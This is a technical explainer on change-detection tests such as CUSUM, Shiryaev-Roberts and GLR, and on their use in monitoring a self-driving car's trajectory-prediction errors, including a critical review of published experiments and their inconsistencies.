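| MTFA | Single-reading rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 74 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
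| 53 minutes | 74 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 97 hours | 53 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

Small shifts still take a long time to detect. The KL divergence depends on the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples ln γ / *D*. At an MTFA of 1,000, the computed delay only triples, from 10.3 to 30.6 readings, because the formula is rough at such a low MTFA. However, the delay added by a further tenfold cut in false alarms rises almost fourfold, from 4.6 to 18 readings. With a shift of 0.01 and the same MTFA, detection takes 819 readings on average. The test is nearly useless there, because an alarm would come after 1,000 readings on average even without a shift.

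In a simulated run by Xie and colleagues, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected a shift of 0.1 after 60 readings. According to these tables, the MTFA at that threshold is only about 1,000 readings, and the average delay after a change at the start is about 240, so this run was faster than average.

### The Shiryaev-Roberts test

Where CUSUM follows the richest gambler, the Shiryaev-Roberts test adds up everyone's money. Its statistic follows the recursion

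R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × *g*(x_t)/*f*(x_t), starting from R_0 = 0,

and it raises an alarm at a threshold *A*, which guarantees an MTFA of at least *A*. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, obtained a stopping rule as a limit of Bayesian rules. Shiryaev's Bayesian test raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened is high enough, and it turns into the Shiryaev-Roberts test as changes become ever rarer.

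Shiryaev's test obeys a similar logarithmic law, except that the known risk of a change counts as extra evidence. This adds 0.01 per reading to the KL divergence if the change comes after 100 readings on average, and a negligible amount if faults are rare. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, a hundredfold cut in the probability of false alarm, from 0.056 to 0.00056 per cent, lengthened the average delay from 18.6 to 27.6 readings. The increase of 9.05 readings was close to the 9.03 that the law predicts.

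CUSUM is the best test when the worst case matters, and Shiryaev-Roberts is the best when a monitor restarts after many false alarms before a change in the distant future. Moustakides and colleagues worked out how much this matters in practice. Their delays for an MTFA of 1,000 readings are:

| Shift | CUSUM, change at the start | Shiryaev-Roberts, change at the start | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev-Roberts, distant change |
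|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.01 | 819 | 955 | 683 | 485 |

For shifts of half a standard deviation or more, the tests differ by less than four readings, so the choice hardly matters for a monitor that takes ten readings a second. It could matter for a monitor that takes one reading per flight and must detect a slow, slight deterioration.

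Part of the gap at the start arises because the Shiryaev-Roberts sum needs time to build up from zero. Two variants start the sum above zero, one at a random value and the other at a fixed value. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the conditional average delay of both approaches the best possible as the MTFA grows. The random version is hard to use because its starting distribution is difficult to compute.

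### When the size of the shift is unknown

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows *g*, but nobody can say in advance how much a particular snowfall will raise a car's prediction errors. A wrong *g* lengthens the detection delay, but the MTFA guarantee still holds as long as *f* is right, because the bets are then fair for any density *g*.

The simplest remedy is to design CUSUM for the smallest shift worth detecting, δ. Each reading then adds δ(*x* − δ/2) to the sum, where δ/2 is the reference value, the level above which a reading counts as evidence of a shift. After an actual rise of μ, the sum climbs by δ(μ − δ/2) per reading. A shift larger than δ takes only slightly longer to detect than it would with a test designed for that shift. For example, if the actual rise is 2, the sum climbs by 1.5 per reading in a test designed for a rise of 1, compared with 2 in a test designed for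 a rise of 2. At an MTFA of one million, the simple formula gives about 9 readings instead of 7.

A shift smaller than expected is more of a problem. If the mean rises by only 0.5, the sum in the same test has no upward drift and reaches the threshold by chance after roughly 170 readings. A CUSUM designed for 0.5 would need about half as many. Below 0.5 the drift stays negative even after the change, and the delay no longer follows the logarithmic law. The design shift should therefore be close to the smallest shift that matters. More generally, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe robust tests, which use the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart among those the engineer considers possible. Such a test keeps the simple recursion, and for some shifts and moderate false-alarm limits it can detect the change significantly faster than the more elaborate method below.

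Another option is to run several CUSUMs side by side, for instance three for shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2, which takes only three times the computation of one. Raising each of the three thresholds by ln 3, or about 1.1, preserves the guarantee on the MTFA, because it is as if each gambler had split the dollar equally among three kinds of bet. The higher threshold adds about 2 readings to the delay for a shift of 1, and about 9 for a shift of 0.5.

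At each step, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test finds the starting point and size of shift that best explain the readings. For a change in the mean of normal readings with a standard deviation of 1, its statistic is the largest value, over all *n*, of the squared sum of the last *n* readings divided by 2*n*. In the eleven-reading example, the last six readings add up to 8.0, so the statistic is 64/12, or 5.3, and the estimated shift is 1.33. Lorden showed that this test attains ln γ / *D* for every size of shift within the assumed range, as if the engineer had known the shift in advance.

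However, that result holds only for very large γ. At a realistic MTFA, fitting the shift produces more false alarms, so the threshold has to rise. *Beyond boundaries* gives Lorden's bound on this effect. For an MTFA of one million and a smallest shift of 0.5, the bound raises the threshold from 13.8 to 18.8, which delays the detection of a rise of 1 by 10 readings. But according to the survey, the bound is usually much too pessimistic. A sharper approximation raises the threshold by only about 1.4 plus a constant, but it has no guarantee.

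The larger drawback of the GLR test is computation. The test generally has no recursion, so the monitor has to keep its past readings and reconsider every possible starting point of the shift each time a new reading arrives. After an hour at ten readings a second, that means 36,000 checks per new reading. With complicated models, each check may be a hard optimisation problem. Engineers therefore limit the search to a window of recent readings. Lai showed that such tests can still be asymptotically optimal if the window is long enough for the false-alarm limit. For a smallest shift of 0.5 and an MTFA of one million, ln γ / *D* is 111 readings, so a window of 50 would be too short. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) counts Lai's computationally efficient procedures among those that remain influential.

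A mixture test replaces the search for the best shift with a weighted average over all shifts. Without a shift, each likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1, and so does their weighted average. A threshold of γ on this average therefore guarantees an MTFA of at least γ without any correction. The delay also approaches ln γ / *D* for every shift that the engineer gives some weight, but at a finite MTFA it is longer for shifts with little weight. Like the GLR test, the mixture test generally needs the old readings, or a window of them.

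Lorden and Pollak later proposed a compromise that estimates the shift from earlier readings only and applies that estimate to the new reading. The bet remains fair because the gambler chooses it before seeing the new reading. *Beyond boundaries* describes these adaptive tests as computationally simpler than the GLR version of CUSUM.

### When the model of normal operation is wrong

An error in *f* is more serious, because the bets are then no longer fair and the guarantee on the MTFA no longer holds. *Mismatched CUSUM* is a term for a test that runs on the wrong likelihood ratio, as in the title of *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (2024). For light-tailed readings a simple approximation shows how much damage such a mismatch can do. The MTFA grows roughly as e^(*rb*), where

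*r* = 2 × (downward drift per reading) / (variance per reading).

When the model is correct, *r* is 1. Any error that weakens the downward drift or increases the variance reduces *r*. Because *r* is in the exponent, the loss is greatest for monitors with a high threshold.

The table gives approximate values for a CUSUM designed for a rise of 1, with a threshold of about 12 and an intended MTFA of one million readings (27.8 hours). The values come from a formula by the statistician David Siegmund, and Moustakides and colleagues call a version of it fairly accurate for small shifts.

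| Error in the model of normal readings | *r* | Actual MTFA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 28 hours |
| Mean is 0.1 higher than assumed | 0.8 | about 3 hours |
| Standard deviation is 1.1, not 1 | 0.83 | about 4 hours |
| Neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.1 | 0.82 | about 3 hours |
| Mean is 0.25 higher | 0.5 | about 9 minutes |
| Neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.33 | about 1 minute |
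| Mean is 0.5 higher | 0 | about 17 seconds |

If the true mean is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than assumed, false alarms become about nine times as frequent, even though an error that small is hardly visible in a plot. Tests designed for smaller shifts are more sensitive to this error. With a design shift of 0.5 standard deviations, it cuts the MTFA from 28 hours to about 42 minutes. If the true mean is lower than assumed, false alarms become rarer but detection takes longer.

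For independent readings with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated mean is one divided by the square root of the number of readings. An estimate from 100 readings therefore has an error of about 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 readings, or 17 minutes at ten a second, and much longer if the readings are correlated. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it often reasonable to treat *f* as known, because changes are rare and there is time to study normal operation first. That is plausible for an aircraft sensor with years of records, but less so for a car whose normal conditions differ from trip to trip.

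A monitor can also estimate the baseline as it runs. Huang and Veeravalli analyse a GLR test that compares the mean of the earlier readings with the mean of the later ones, so neither distribution has to be known in full. Their guarantee requires a stretch of normal readings at the start. For a rise of one standard deviation, a ten-hour flight at ten readings a second and a 1 per cent limit on false alarms, their formula gives a stretch of about 1,400 readings, or 2.4 minutes. The test is then guaranteed to detect the rise within about another 1,400 readings, except in a small share of cases. Both figures are four times as large for a rise half the size. The test is probably much faster than this in typical use, but the guarantee shows how much harder it is to prove a short delay when *f* is unknown.

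In *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, Mei (2006) fixes the acceptable delay for one *g* and tries to minimise the frequency of false alarms. The usual approach fixes the false-alarm rate for one assumed *f*. Mei's approach makes sense when the engineer knows the dangerous condition better than the many forms that normal operation can take.

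Heavy tails cause a different kind of failure, in which one extreme reading sets off the alarm. The log-likelihood ratio *x* − 0.5 has no upper limit, so a single reading of 12.5 is enough to reach a threshold of 12. Normally distributed readings practically never get that high, but readings that follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, exceed 12.5 about once in 9,300 readings. False alarms then occur at least every 15 minutes or so on average, instead of every 28 hours. Raising the threshold reduces them only slowly, because extreme readings become rare much more gradually in this distribution than in a normal one.

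Using the right density solves this problem. For the scaled *t* distribution, the log-likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.9, and for a reading of 12.5 it is only 0.3, because such an outlier is almost as likely before the change as after it. If the exact density is unknown, a designer can cap how much any one reading adds to the sum, though this slightly slows detection of large, genuine shifts.

Correlated readings need a different correction. If each reading resembles the one before, a chance run of high values lasts longer and raises the sum further. Xie and colleagues describe a generalized CUSUM that replaces *f* and *g* with the density of each reading given the earlier ones, so that only the unexpected part of a reading counts. A threshold of ln γ again guarantees an MTFA of γ, and under suitable conditions the delay is ln γ divided by the average evidence per reading, as before. But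 the monitor needs a good model of the correlation, and it has to store all earlier readings unless the dependence reaches back only a few.

Correlated readings also carry less evidence, and no test can make up for that loss. If each reading depends on the previous one with a correlation of 0.5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation yields a third as much evidence per reading as with independent readings. At an MTFA of one million, the simple formula then gives a delay of 83 readings instead of 28. With a correlation of 0.9, it gives about 525 readings, or 53 seconds at ten readings a second, and sampling the same signal more often would do little to shorten that time.

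## Monitoring a car's predictions of other vehicles

In 2024 Guo and colleagues applied CUSUM to a self-driving car's forecasts of how the vehicles around it will move. They revised the study in 2025, and Guo and Su date its journal version to March 2026. In one of its examples, a car shifts slightly within its lane to avoid debris. The predictor in a following car may mistake this for the start of a lane change, making that car brake hard and risk being hit from behind. Guo and colleagues call such scenes deceptive because a human observer would hardly notice anything unusual. A monitor can still detect the problem because the forecast turns out to be wrong.

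### From a forecast to one error number

At each time step, the predictor takes a neighbouring vehicle's last few positions and forecasts its next *L* positions. The monitor keeps the forecast until the vehicle has driven that stretch, then measures the distance between each forecast position p̂ and the actual position p. The average displacement error (ADE) of a forecast made at step *t* is the mean of these distances:

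ADE_t = (‖p̂_{t+1} − p_{t+1}‖ + … + ‖p̂_{t+L} − p_{t+L}‖) / *L*

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last position only:

FDE_t = ‖p̂_{t+L} − p_{t+L}‖

If a forecast of three positions misses by 0.5, 1.0 and 2.1 metres, its ADE is 1.2 metres and its FDE is 2.1 metres. The study also uses the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance. RMSE gives large misses more weight and is about 1.4 metres in this example.

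Each of these measures feeds one number per time step into the CUSUM statistic. The number doesn't include the direction of the error, so a forecast two metres too far left gives the same value as one two metres too far ahead.

### Three levels of knowledge

CUSUM needs a density *f* for the errors in normal driving and a density *g* for the errors after the change. Guo and colleagues found that each fits a Gaussian mixture, here a weighted sum of two normal distributions, rather than a single bell curve. They compared three versions of the test, which differ in how much the engineer knows about *f* and *g*.

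CUSUM Mix uses the fitted mixtures for both densities. CUSUM Sinmix keeps the mixture for normal errors but replaces *g* with a single Gaussian with the right mean and variance. This is more realistic, since a developer may have plenty of normal driving data but only a rough idea of the errors in an unfamiliar scene. CUSUM Single uses one Gaussian for errors before the change and another for errors after it, again with the right means and variances.

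The two approximate tests add up ln *ĝ*(ε)/*f̂*(ε), where ε is the error and the hats mark the densities that the engineer actually uses. Such a test can still work if the sum drifts in the right direction:

- before the change, the average of ln *ĝ*(ε)/*f̂*(ε) must be negative;
- after the change, it must be positive.

The average after the change is the KL divergence of the true *g* from *f̂* minus its divergence from *ĝ*. It is positive, as required, if the model of changed errors fits the changed errors better than the model of normal errors does. Before the change, the model of normal errors must be the better fit, or false alarms come quickly. If the model of changed errors is not the better fit after the change, only chance fluctuations can set off the alarm.

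Guo and colleagues calculated these averages for the ADE of a predictor called GRIP++ on ApolloScape, a set of city traffic recordings. The last column gives the detection delays from their main experiment.

| Test | Average per reading before the change | Average per reading after the change | Delay in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM Mix | −1.69 | 1.98 | 3 |
| CUSUM Sinmix | −1.08 | 0.95 | 5 |
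| CUSUM Single | −0.72 | 0.54 | 8 |

All the signs are correct. Replacing the mixture for *g* with a single normal distribution reduces the evidence per reading by about half, and replacing both mixtures reduces it by almost three quarters.

However, the right signs do not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. CUSUM Sinmix keeps the usual guarantee on the MTFA because it uses the correct *f*. CUSUM Single lacks this guarantee, so an engineer would have to find its threshold by running it on normal driving data.

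### A test for an unknown shift

When even the mean and variance of the changed errors are unknown, the study uses a robust test. It shifts the density of normal errors toward larger values by a fixed amount κ, the smallest increase the engineer wants to detect. Each reading ε then adds ln *f*(ε − κ)/*f*(ε) to the sum. Guo and Su state that if the true increase is κ or more, the test is asymptotically minimax robust, meaning that its worst-case delay over all such increases approaches the best possible as false alarms become rare.

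Too large a κ can make the test ineffective, as with any CUSUM designed for too large a shift. Guo and colleagues considered a true shift of 2.5 and test shifts κ of 1, 5 and 10. If errors under normal conditions followed a single Gaussian distribution, the sum after the change would drift upward for κ = 1, have no drift for κ = 5 and drift strongly downward for κ = 10. The exact limit is different for a mixture, but a small κ is still the safe choice.

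The guarantee also assumes that the change moves the whole distribution up by the same amount. Snow might instead leave most forecasts as good as before and make a few much worse. When κ suits the shift, the robust test can detect a change faster than an ordinary CUSUM that assumes the wrong distribution. In a later comparison by Guo and Su, the robust test took 16.4 steps with a κ of 2, while the ordinary CUSUM took 25.8 at the same false-alarm limit.

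### The experiment

Guo and colleagues used three public datasets. ApolloScape has about 50 minutes of labelled city traffic, NGSIM has 45 minutes from two American freeways, and nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. They tested two neural-network predictors. GRIP++ represents the interactions between vehicles as a graph, and FQA uses an attention mechanism to weight each neighbouring vehicle by how much it matters.

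Guo and colleagues made all the changes in the experiment artificially, using a method from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022). None was a recorded event such as the start of snowfall. The method adjusts a vehicle's recorded positions step by step to make the resulting forecast as wrong as possible. It moves no position by more than one metre, and it keeps speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. Lanes are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can move a metre to either side without leaving it.

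These small changes in the path cause large errors in the forecast. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, the average ADE rose from 1.68 to 4.15 metres and the FDE from 2.11 to 8.73 metres. The effect was weaker on nuScenes, where the ADE rose from 5.82 to 8.16 metres. Some of the reported errors can't be right as defined. The RMSE of a forecast is never smaller than its ADE, but for GRIP++ on NGSIM the reported normal RMSE is 1.23 metres and the ADE is 4.35 metres.

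To compare the tests fairly, Guo and colleagues set their thresholds to give the same MTFA. They then ran 10,000 trials with the change at the start, which is the worst case for CUSUM. On ApolloScape, with GRIP++ and the ADE, the three CUSUM versions took 3, 5 and 8 readings to detect the change. Two older methods, the Z-score and the chi-square test, took 15 and 50.

The Z-score measures how many standard deviations the latest error lies from the average of recent errors. It therefore tests one error at a time, and after a lasting change, the new errors gradually fill its baseline until they look normal. The chi-square test compares the errors in a recent window with those expected in normal driving. Beating these methods shows the benefit of accumulating evidence, but neither is a strong competitor for detecting a lasting shift.

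It is also unclear how the Z-score could detect a change at the start of a trial, unless its window already contained normal errors. A workshop version of the study, with 5,000 trials and the change at step 1,000, reports the same five delays. That is plausible for CUSUM, because a later change shortens its delay only slightly, but the Z-score should behave quite differently in the two designs.

In the first version of the study, delays were even shorter, with CUSUM Mix averaging 0.81 readings on ApolloScape. The false-alarm figures are hard to interpret because the table labels them as percentages, while the text gives the Z-score's 0.367 as more than 35 per cent but CUSUM Mix's 0.025 as 0.025 per cent. If the figures are fractions, CUSUM Mix raised a false alarm in 2.5 per cent of runs on ApolloScape, and in 24 per cent of runs on nuScenes when it used the FDE.

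### Checking the delays against the logarithmic law

The revised study illustrates the monitor with a single run on ApolloScape. The change occurs at step 490, and the sum passes a threshold of 7 at step 504, a delay of 14 readings. With the reported divergence of 1.98, the logarithmic law predicts a delay of 7/1.98, or about 3.5 readings, a quarter of the observed delay.

A likely explanation is that the run used CUSUM Single. The first version of the study describes the errors in this example as Gaussian and introduces mixtures only afterwards. Dividing 7 by CUSUM Single's average of 0.54 gives 13 readings, close to the observed 14. (The first version and the workshop version put the alarm at step 507, a delay of 17, which is also much closer to 13 than to 3.5.)

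The average delays of 3, 5 and 8 readings are also consistent with the law. Multiplying each delay by the test's average evidence per reading gives implied thresholds of 5.9, 4.8 and 4.3. These are fairly similar, so the tests differ in speed mostly because they get different amounts of evidence from each reading.

Guo and colleagues do not state the common MTFA in their text, but the law gives a rough estimate. For CUSUM Mix, a threshold of 5.9 corresponds to an MTFA of about 380 readings. Because the delay of 3 is rounded, the MTFA could be anywhere from about 140 to 1,000 readings. At ApolloScape's two readings a second, that means a false alarm every one to nine minutes, which is far too often for a car on the road. But a stricter limit need not add much delay. For one false alarm in 100 hours, the law predicts a delay of about 7 readings, provided that the mixtures describe the errors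 well.

That proviso matters because the study gives conflicting figures for the divergence. For FQA on ApolloScape, the divergence is 1.01 in one table and 0.2026 in another that appears to report the same quantity. With a threshold of 7, the predicted delay is 7 readings using the first figure and 35 using the second. The workshop version includes neither table, so it does not resolve the discrepancy.

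The higher value, 1.01, fits the other results better. Approximating *g* can only reduce the average evidence after the change, so CUSUM Sinmix can't have a higher average than CUSUM Mix. CUSUM Sinmix averages 0.85 for FQA in the study, which is possible if the divergence is 1.01 but not if it is 0.2026.

The workshop version also plots delay against the logarithm of the MTFA, and these delays are longer than in the other results. When the logarithm is 3, CUSUM Sinmix has a delay of 25 readings and CUSUM Single has a delay of 30. If the logarithm is base 10, the MTFA is 1,000 readings, and an average of 0.95 per reading should give CUSUM Sinmix a delay of only about 7 readings.

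In a later paper, Guo and Su used the original study's CUSUM test as a baseline on simulated streams of errors. It took 12 to 19 steps to detect a change at MTFAs of about 1,200 to 2,800 readings. In another comparison, it took 36 steps at a limit printed as "MTFA ≈ 2", which is presumably also a base-10 logarithm. These tests included errors that switch between a low and a high regime, which makes detection harder for a test that assumes one fixed distribution. A delay of three readings therefore seems to reflect favourable conditions rather than typical performance.

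One favourable condition is independence between readings. In the first version, Guo and colleagues measured the time to a false alarm by shuffling their limited set of trajectories 10,000 times, and they used a similar procedure for the detection delay. Shuffling breaks up the correlation between neighbouring readings. That correlation would be strong on a real drive, because forecasts made one frame apart share most of their actual positions (five of six on ApolloScape and 24 of 25 on NGSIM). Detection at the same MTFA would therefore probably take longer on a real drive.

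### The wait for the true path

The delays in the study count readings, starting with the first forecast that the change affects. But the car can't calculate the full error of that forecast until the forecast period is over. The length of this wait depends on the number of frames in a forecast and the frame rate. Zhang and colleagues list both for the datasets:

| Dataset | Frames in a forecast | Frames per second | Wait for the error |
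|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 6 | 2 | 3 seconds |
| NGSIM | 25 | 5 | 5 seconds |
| nuScenes | 12 | 2 | 6 seconds |

According to the first version of Guo and colleagues' study, NGSIM was recorded at ten frames a second. If the predictor used every frame, it would wait 2.5 seconds.

Adding the wait changes how the tests compare. The next table assumes that each ApolloScape reading is one frame, or half a second.

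| Test | Delay in readings | Delay in seconds | Delay including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM Mix | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 seconds |
| CUSUM Sinmix | 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 seconds |
| CUSUM Single | 8 | 4 | 7 seconds |
| Z-score | 15 | 7.5 | 10.5 seconds |
| Chi-square | 50 | 25 | 28 seconds |

CUSUM Mix spends two thirds of the total time waiting for the true path, so a better test could shorten that total only a little. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres in 4.5 seconds. In the illustrated run, the alarm would come 10 seconds after the change instead of 7. Computing time is negligible by comparison, as Guo and Su measured 4.3 milliseconds per step for this kind of monitor.

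Guo and Su note that a car can observe the prediction error as the true paths emerge. So at two frames a second, the monitor could score the first forecast position after half a second instead of waiting for the sixth. The earlier score would provide less evidence, because forecasts usually go further wrong at longer range. In the ApolloScape experiment, the artificial shift raised the FDE about fourfold but the ADE only about two and a half times. An engineer would have to test whether this weaker but earlier score leads to an earlier alarm.

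The full wait also doesn't apply to every kind of change. If a neighbouring vehicle starts to drive differently, forecasts made just before the change will also be wrong, because they extend past it. The first errors can then appear in the readings almost at once. In the experiment, however, the change is in the past positions given to the predictor, so it affects only forecasts made afterwards.

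A few extra seconds of delay may not matter much for a slow or lasting shift, such as an hour of snow, since the monitor can still warn the car for most of the drive. The delay matters more for a sudden hazard. In the debris example, the car behind may brake as soon as it receives the first bad forecast, several seconds before the monitor can calculate that forecast's error. This kind of monitor can therefore report that the predictor has become unreliable, but it can't prevent the first mistake.

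### Artificial and natural shifts

Guo and Su use artificial shifts because measuring a detection delay requires knowing when the shift began, which is often unclear for natural shifts. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found that perturbing the data, one way to create an artificial shift, was the most common approach to testing or improving robustness, and mentions that perturbations are easy to construct.

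Guo and Su say that the perturbations model the observable effects of real hazards, including sensor failures, emergency vehicles cutting in and snow-covered roads. The size of the movements may well be realistic, but the method chooses them unrealistically, by searching the small changes that the limits allow for one that makes the prediction error as large as possible. Because the monitor uses this error to detect shift, the shift may be easy for it to detect even when it is nearly invisible to a person.

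A natural shift could affect the errors much less. For normal distributions with the same variance, a divergence of 1.98 corresponds to a rise of about two standard deviations. If snow raised the errors by only half a standard deviation, even a test designed for that rise would need about 48 readings instead of 3. At two readings a second, detection would take about 24 seconds, plus the wait for the true path.

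Guo and colleagues also fitted *g* to errors from the same kind of perturbation they used in the trials, which an engineer could not do for a hazard that nobody has recorded. The CUSUM Mix results show what is possible with full knowledge of the change, and even CUSUM Single needs the right mean and variance. The robust test is therefore more relevant for unforeseen hazards.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their artificially altered paths also change acceleration unusually often, so they designed two detectors based only on acceleration. Such a detector can work as soon as the positions arrive, without waiting for the true path. A simple check of the predictor's input might therefore beat CUSUM on this shift. Snow or an unfamiliar road layout might not cause these frequent changes in acceleration, and prediction error could then be the better signal.

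Natural shifts also tend to develop gradually. Suppose that snow steadily raises the errors by two standard deviations over ten minutes, and that the monitor uses a CUSUM designed for a rise of that size. For the first five minutes, the rise is less than half that size, so the sum has no upward drift and an alarm depends on chance fluctuations. Measuring the delay from the start of the snow would make the monitor seem very slow, but measuring it from the end of the ten minutes could make the alarm seem early. An experiment with a sudden change avoids this problem, but its delays are a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in a gradual change.

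The experiment is more directly relevant to deliberate attacks, for which Zhang and colleagues devised the method. In their scenario, an attacker drives close to a self-driving car along a path chosen to mislead its predictor. They designed one version of the attack to spoil a single forecast and, because real dangers usually last longer than one frame, another to spoil several in a row. Guo and colleagues used the single-forecast version. When applied to consecutive frames of one drive, it can assign different altered positions to the same moment, which no real car could follow. The version for several forecasts would be a more realistic test of a monitor that depends on lasting evidence.

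Recordings of real traffic could provide a different kind of test. *T4P* (2024), a study of predictors that keep learning while in use, evaluated them on shifts between four driving datasets: nuScenes, Lyft, Waymo and Interaction. A monitor could track a predictor's errors on one dataset and then on another, with the switch at a known time. Nobody would have selected the new scenes to make the errors as large as possible. But the switch would still be sudden, and differences in sensors and labelling could cause part of the rise in errors.

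False alarms are easier to study on natural data, because studying them requires only long stretches of normal driving and no known change. The three datasets are too small for this. ApolloScape and NGSIM each contain less than an hour of traffic, and nuScenes has about five and a half hours in 20-second pieces. Researchers can reshuffle these recordings to simulate longer drives, but the shuffled prediction errors lack the correlations of a real drive. Researchers would need hundreds of hours of continuous driving to find out whether a monitor raises a false alarm once in ten hours or once in a hundred.

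## Monitoring when normal driving conditions keep changing

Hundreds of hours of driving would take a car through many kinds of traffic, each with its own normal level of prediction error. The CUSUM tests described above compare every error with a single distribution of normal errors. Suppose forecasts miss by 1 metre on average on a quiet highway and by 2 metres at a busy junction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both places. If a CUSUM is built to detect a rise of one standard deviation on the highway, its sum grows by an average of 1.5 per reading at the junction, although nothing is wrong. With a threshold of 12, it raises a false alarm after about eight readings, which takes less than a second at ten readings a second. A CUSUM built for the junction avoids this, but its sum drifts downward on the highway even if a fault doubles the average error from 1 metre to 2.

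### Two levels of normal error

Guo and Su looked for such differences in the three driving datasets and two predictors of the earlier CUSUM study. On a logarithmic scale, the normal errors form two overlapping humps, which they call the low-error and high-error modes. They fitted a normal distribution to each hump and estimated the share of errors in the high-error mode:

| Predictor | NGSIM (freeway) | ApolloScape (city) | nuScenes (city) |
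|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 5.9% | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| FQA | 19.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% |

The share of high errors depends on the predictor as well as the traffic, since FQA has three times as many as GRIP++ on the same freeways. An engineer would therefore have to refit the modes after replacing the predictor.

On the freeways, errors stay low for long periods and rise occasionally when a vehicle merges or changes lanes. At urban intersections, the mode changes often and abruptly, but Guo and Su's 2026 study leaves the exact frequency unclear. Its figures range from 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. The results table labels these as probabilities of staying in the same mode, but the text treats them as rates of switching. If 0.91 is the probability of staying, a mode lasts about 11 steps on average, but if it is the probability of switching,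 the mode changes at almost every step and a monitor has little time to adapt.

The monitor also has to infer the current mode from the errors, because the car cannot look it up. In one sequence that Guo and Su examined, the number of vehicles, their speeds and the map view barely changed when the mode did.

### Mode-Aware CUSUM

Guo and Su's first solution, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, is Mode-Aware CUSUM. It keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. When a new error ε arrives, the monitor does the following:

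1. It estimates the mode *m* by comparing π_m *f*_m(ε) for the two modes, where π_m is the mode's share of normal errors and *f*_m is its density. The larger value wins.
2. It recalculates that mode's threshold from the spread of the last 50 errors in the mode, and smooths the result so that the threshold changes gradually.
3. It updates that mode's sum as in an ordinary CUSUM, using ln *g*(ε)/*f*_m(ε), and raises an alarm if the sum has reached the threshold. The other mode's sum stays as it was.

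Guo and Su compared this monitor with a CUSUM that uses one distribution for all normal errors. They simulated four patterns of switching, with 5,000 runs of 3,000 steps for each. In the Markov pattern, the chance of a switch depends only on the current mode. The table gives the delay and, in brackets, the approximate MTFA, both in steps.

| Pattern | One distribution | Mode-Aware CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
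| Mode never changes | 12.3 (2,800) | 11.8 (3,000) |
| New random mode at every step | 13.8 (1,800) | 12.9 (2,600) |
| Arbitrary sequence | 17.2 (1,350) | 12.0 (2,450) |
| Markov switching | 18.7 (1,200) | 11.2 (2,250) |

Mode-Aware CUSUM improves most on the ordinary CUSUM when modes last for a while and then change. Guo and Su say that they calibrated both tests to a common false-alarm level, but the MTFAs differ by almost a factor of two under Markov switching. The ordinary CUSUM has the shorter MTFA, and a test with more false alarms should be faster, so the new test's advantage would be larger at equal MTFAs.

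However, the second row can't be a valid comparison with the best ordinary CUSUM. If every step has a new random mode, errors under normal conditions are independent draws from a single mixture distribution. By Moustakides's theorem, no test can then have both a shorter worst-case delay and fewer false alarms than CUSUM with the correct mixture. Either the ordinary CUSUM used a poor approximation of the mixture, or the simulated delays are not worst-case delays. Either problem also casts doubt on the size of the advantage in the other rows.

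All these delays are for a monitor that knows *g*, the distribution of errors after the change. In a separate experiment, Mode-Aware CUSUM took 8.2 steps to detect the change when it knew *g* fully, 9.1 steps when it knew only the mean and variance of *g*, and 12.4 steps when it assumed only that errors would rise by at least 1. The false-alarm rate stayed between 0.034 and 0.036. Under Guo and Su's definition, that rate means a false alarm about every 29 steps, so the delays in this experiment are not comparable with those in the table.

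### A threshold in the wrong units

The formula for the threshold in step 2 is

*h*_m = (2/*d*_m²) × ln((1 − β)/α), with *d*_m = *r*_m × (recent standard deviation in mode *m*).

Here α and β are the target probabilities of a false alarm and a miss, and *r*_m sets the smallest shift of interest. Guo and Su use 0.5 for the low-error mode and 0.3 for the high-error mode.

The logarithm comes from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, where it is already the threshold for the sum of log-likelihood ratios. Dividing it by *d*²/2, the average evidence per reading after a shift of *d* standard deviations, gives the expected number of readings until the sum reaches that threshold. The monitor therefore compares an amount of evidence with a number of readings.

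SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, supports this interpretation. The standard CUSUM it describes has a threshold of ln((1 − β)/(α/2))/δ and a reference value of δ/2, with α halved because the chart looks for shifts in both directions. After a shift of δ, the sum rises by δ/2 per reading, so dividing the threshold by the reference value gives the number of readings needed to detect the shift. This ratio is the same as Guo and Su's formula, except that α is halved.

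The formula also lowers the threshold when normal errors become more variable, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose that α and β are both 0.05, and that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on the quiet highway (the low-error mode) and 2 metres at the busy junction (the high-error mode). The threshold is then about 94 on the highway and 16 at the junction. Guo and Su recognise that the low-error threshold can become too strict, and they chose a larger *r* for that mode to moderate it, but the threshold still falls as normal errors become more variable. Converting the errors from metres to centimetres would also divide the threshold by 10,000 without changing the log-likelihood ratios.

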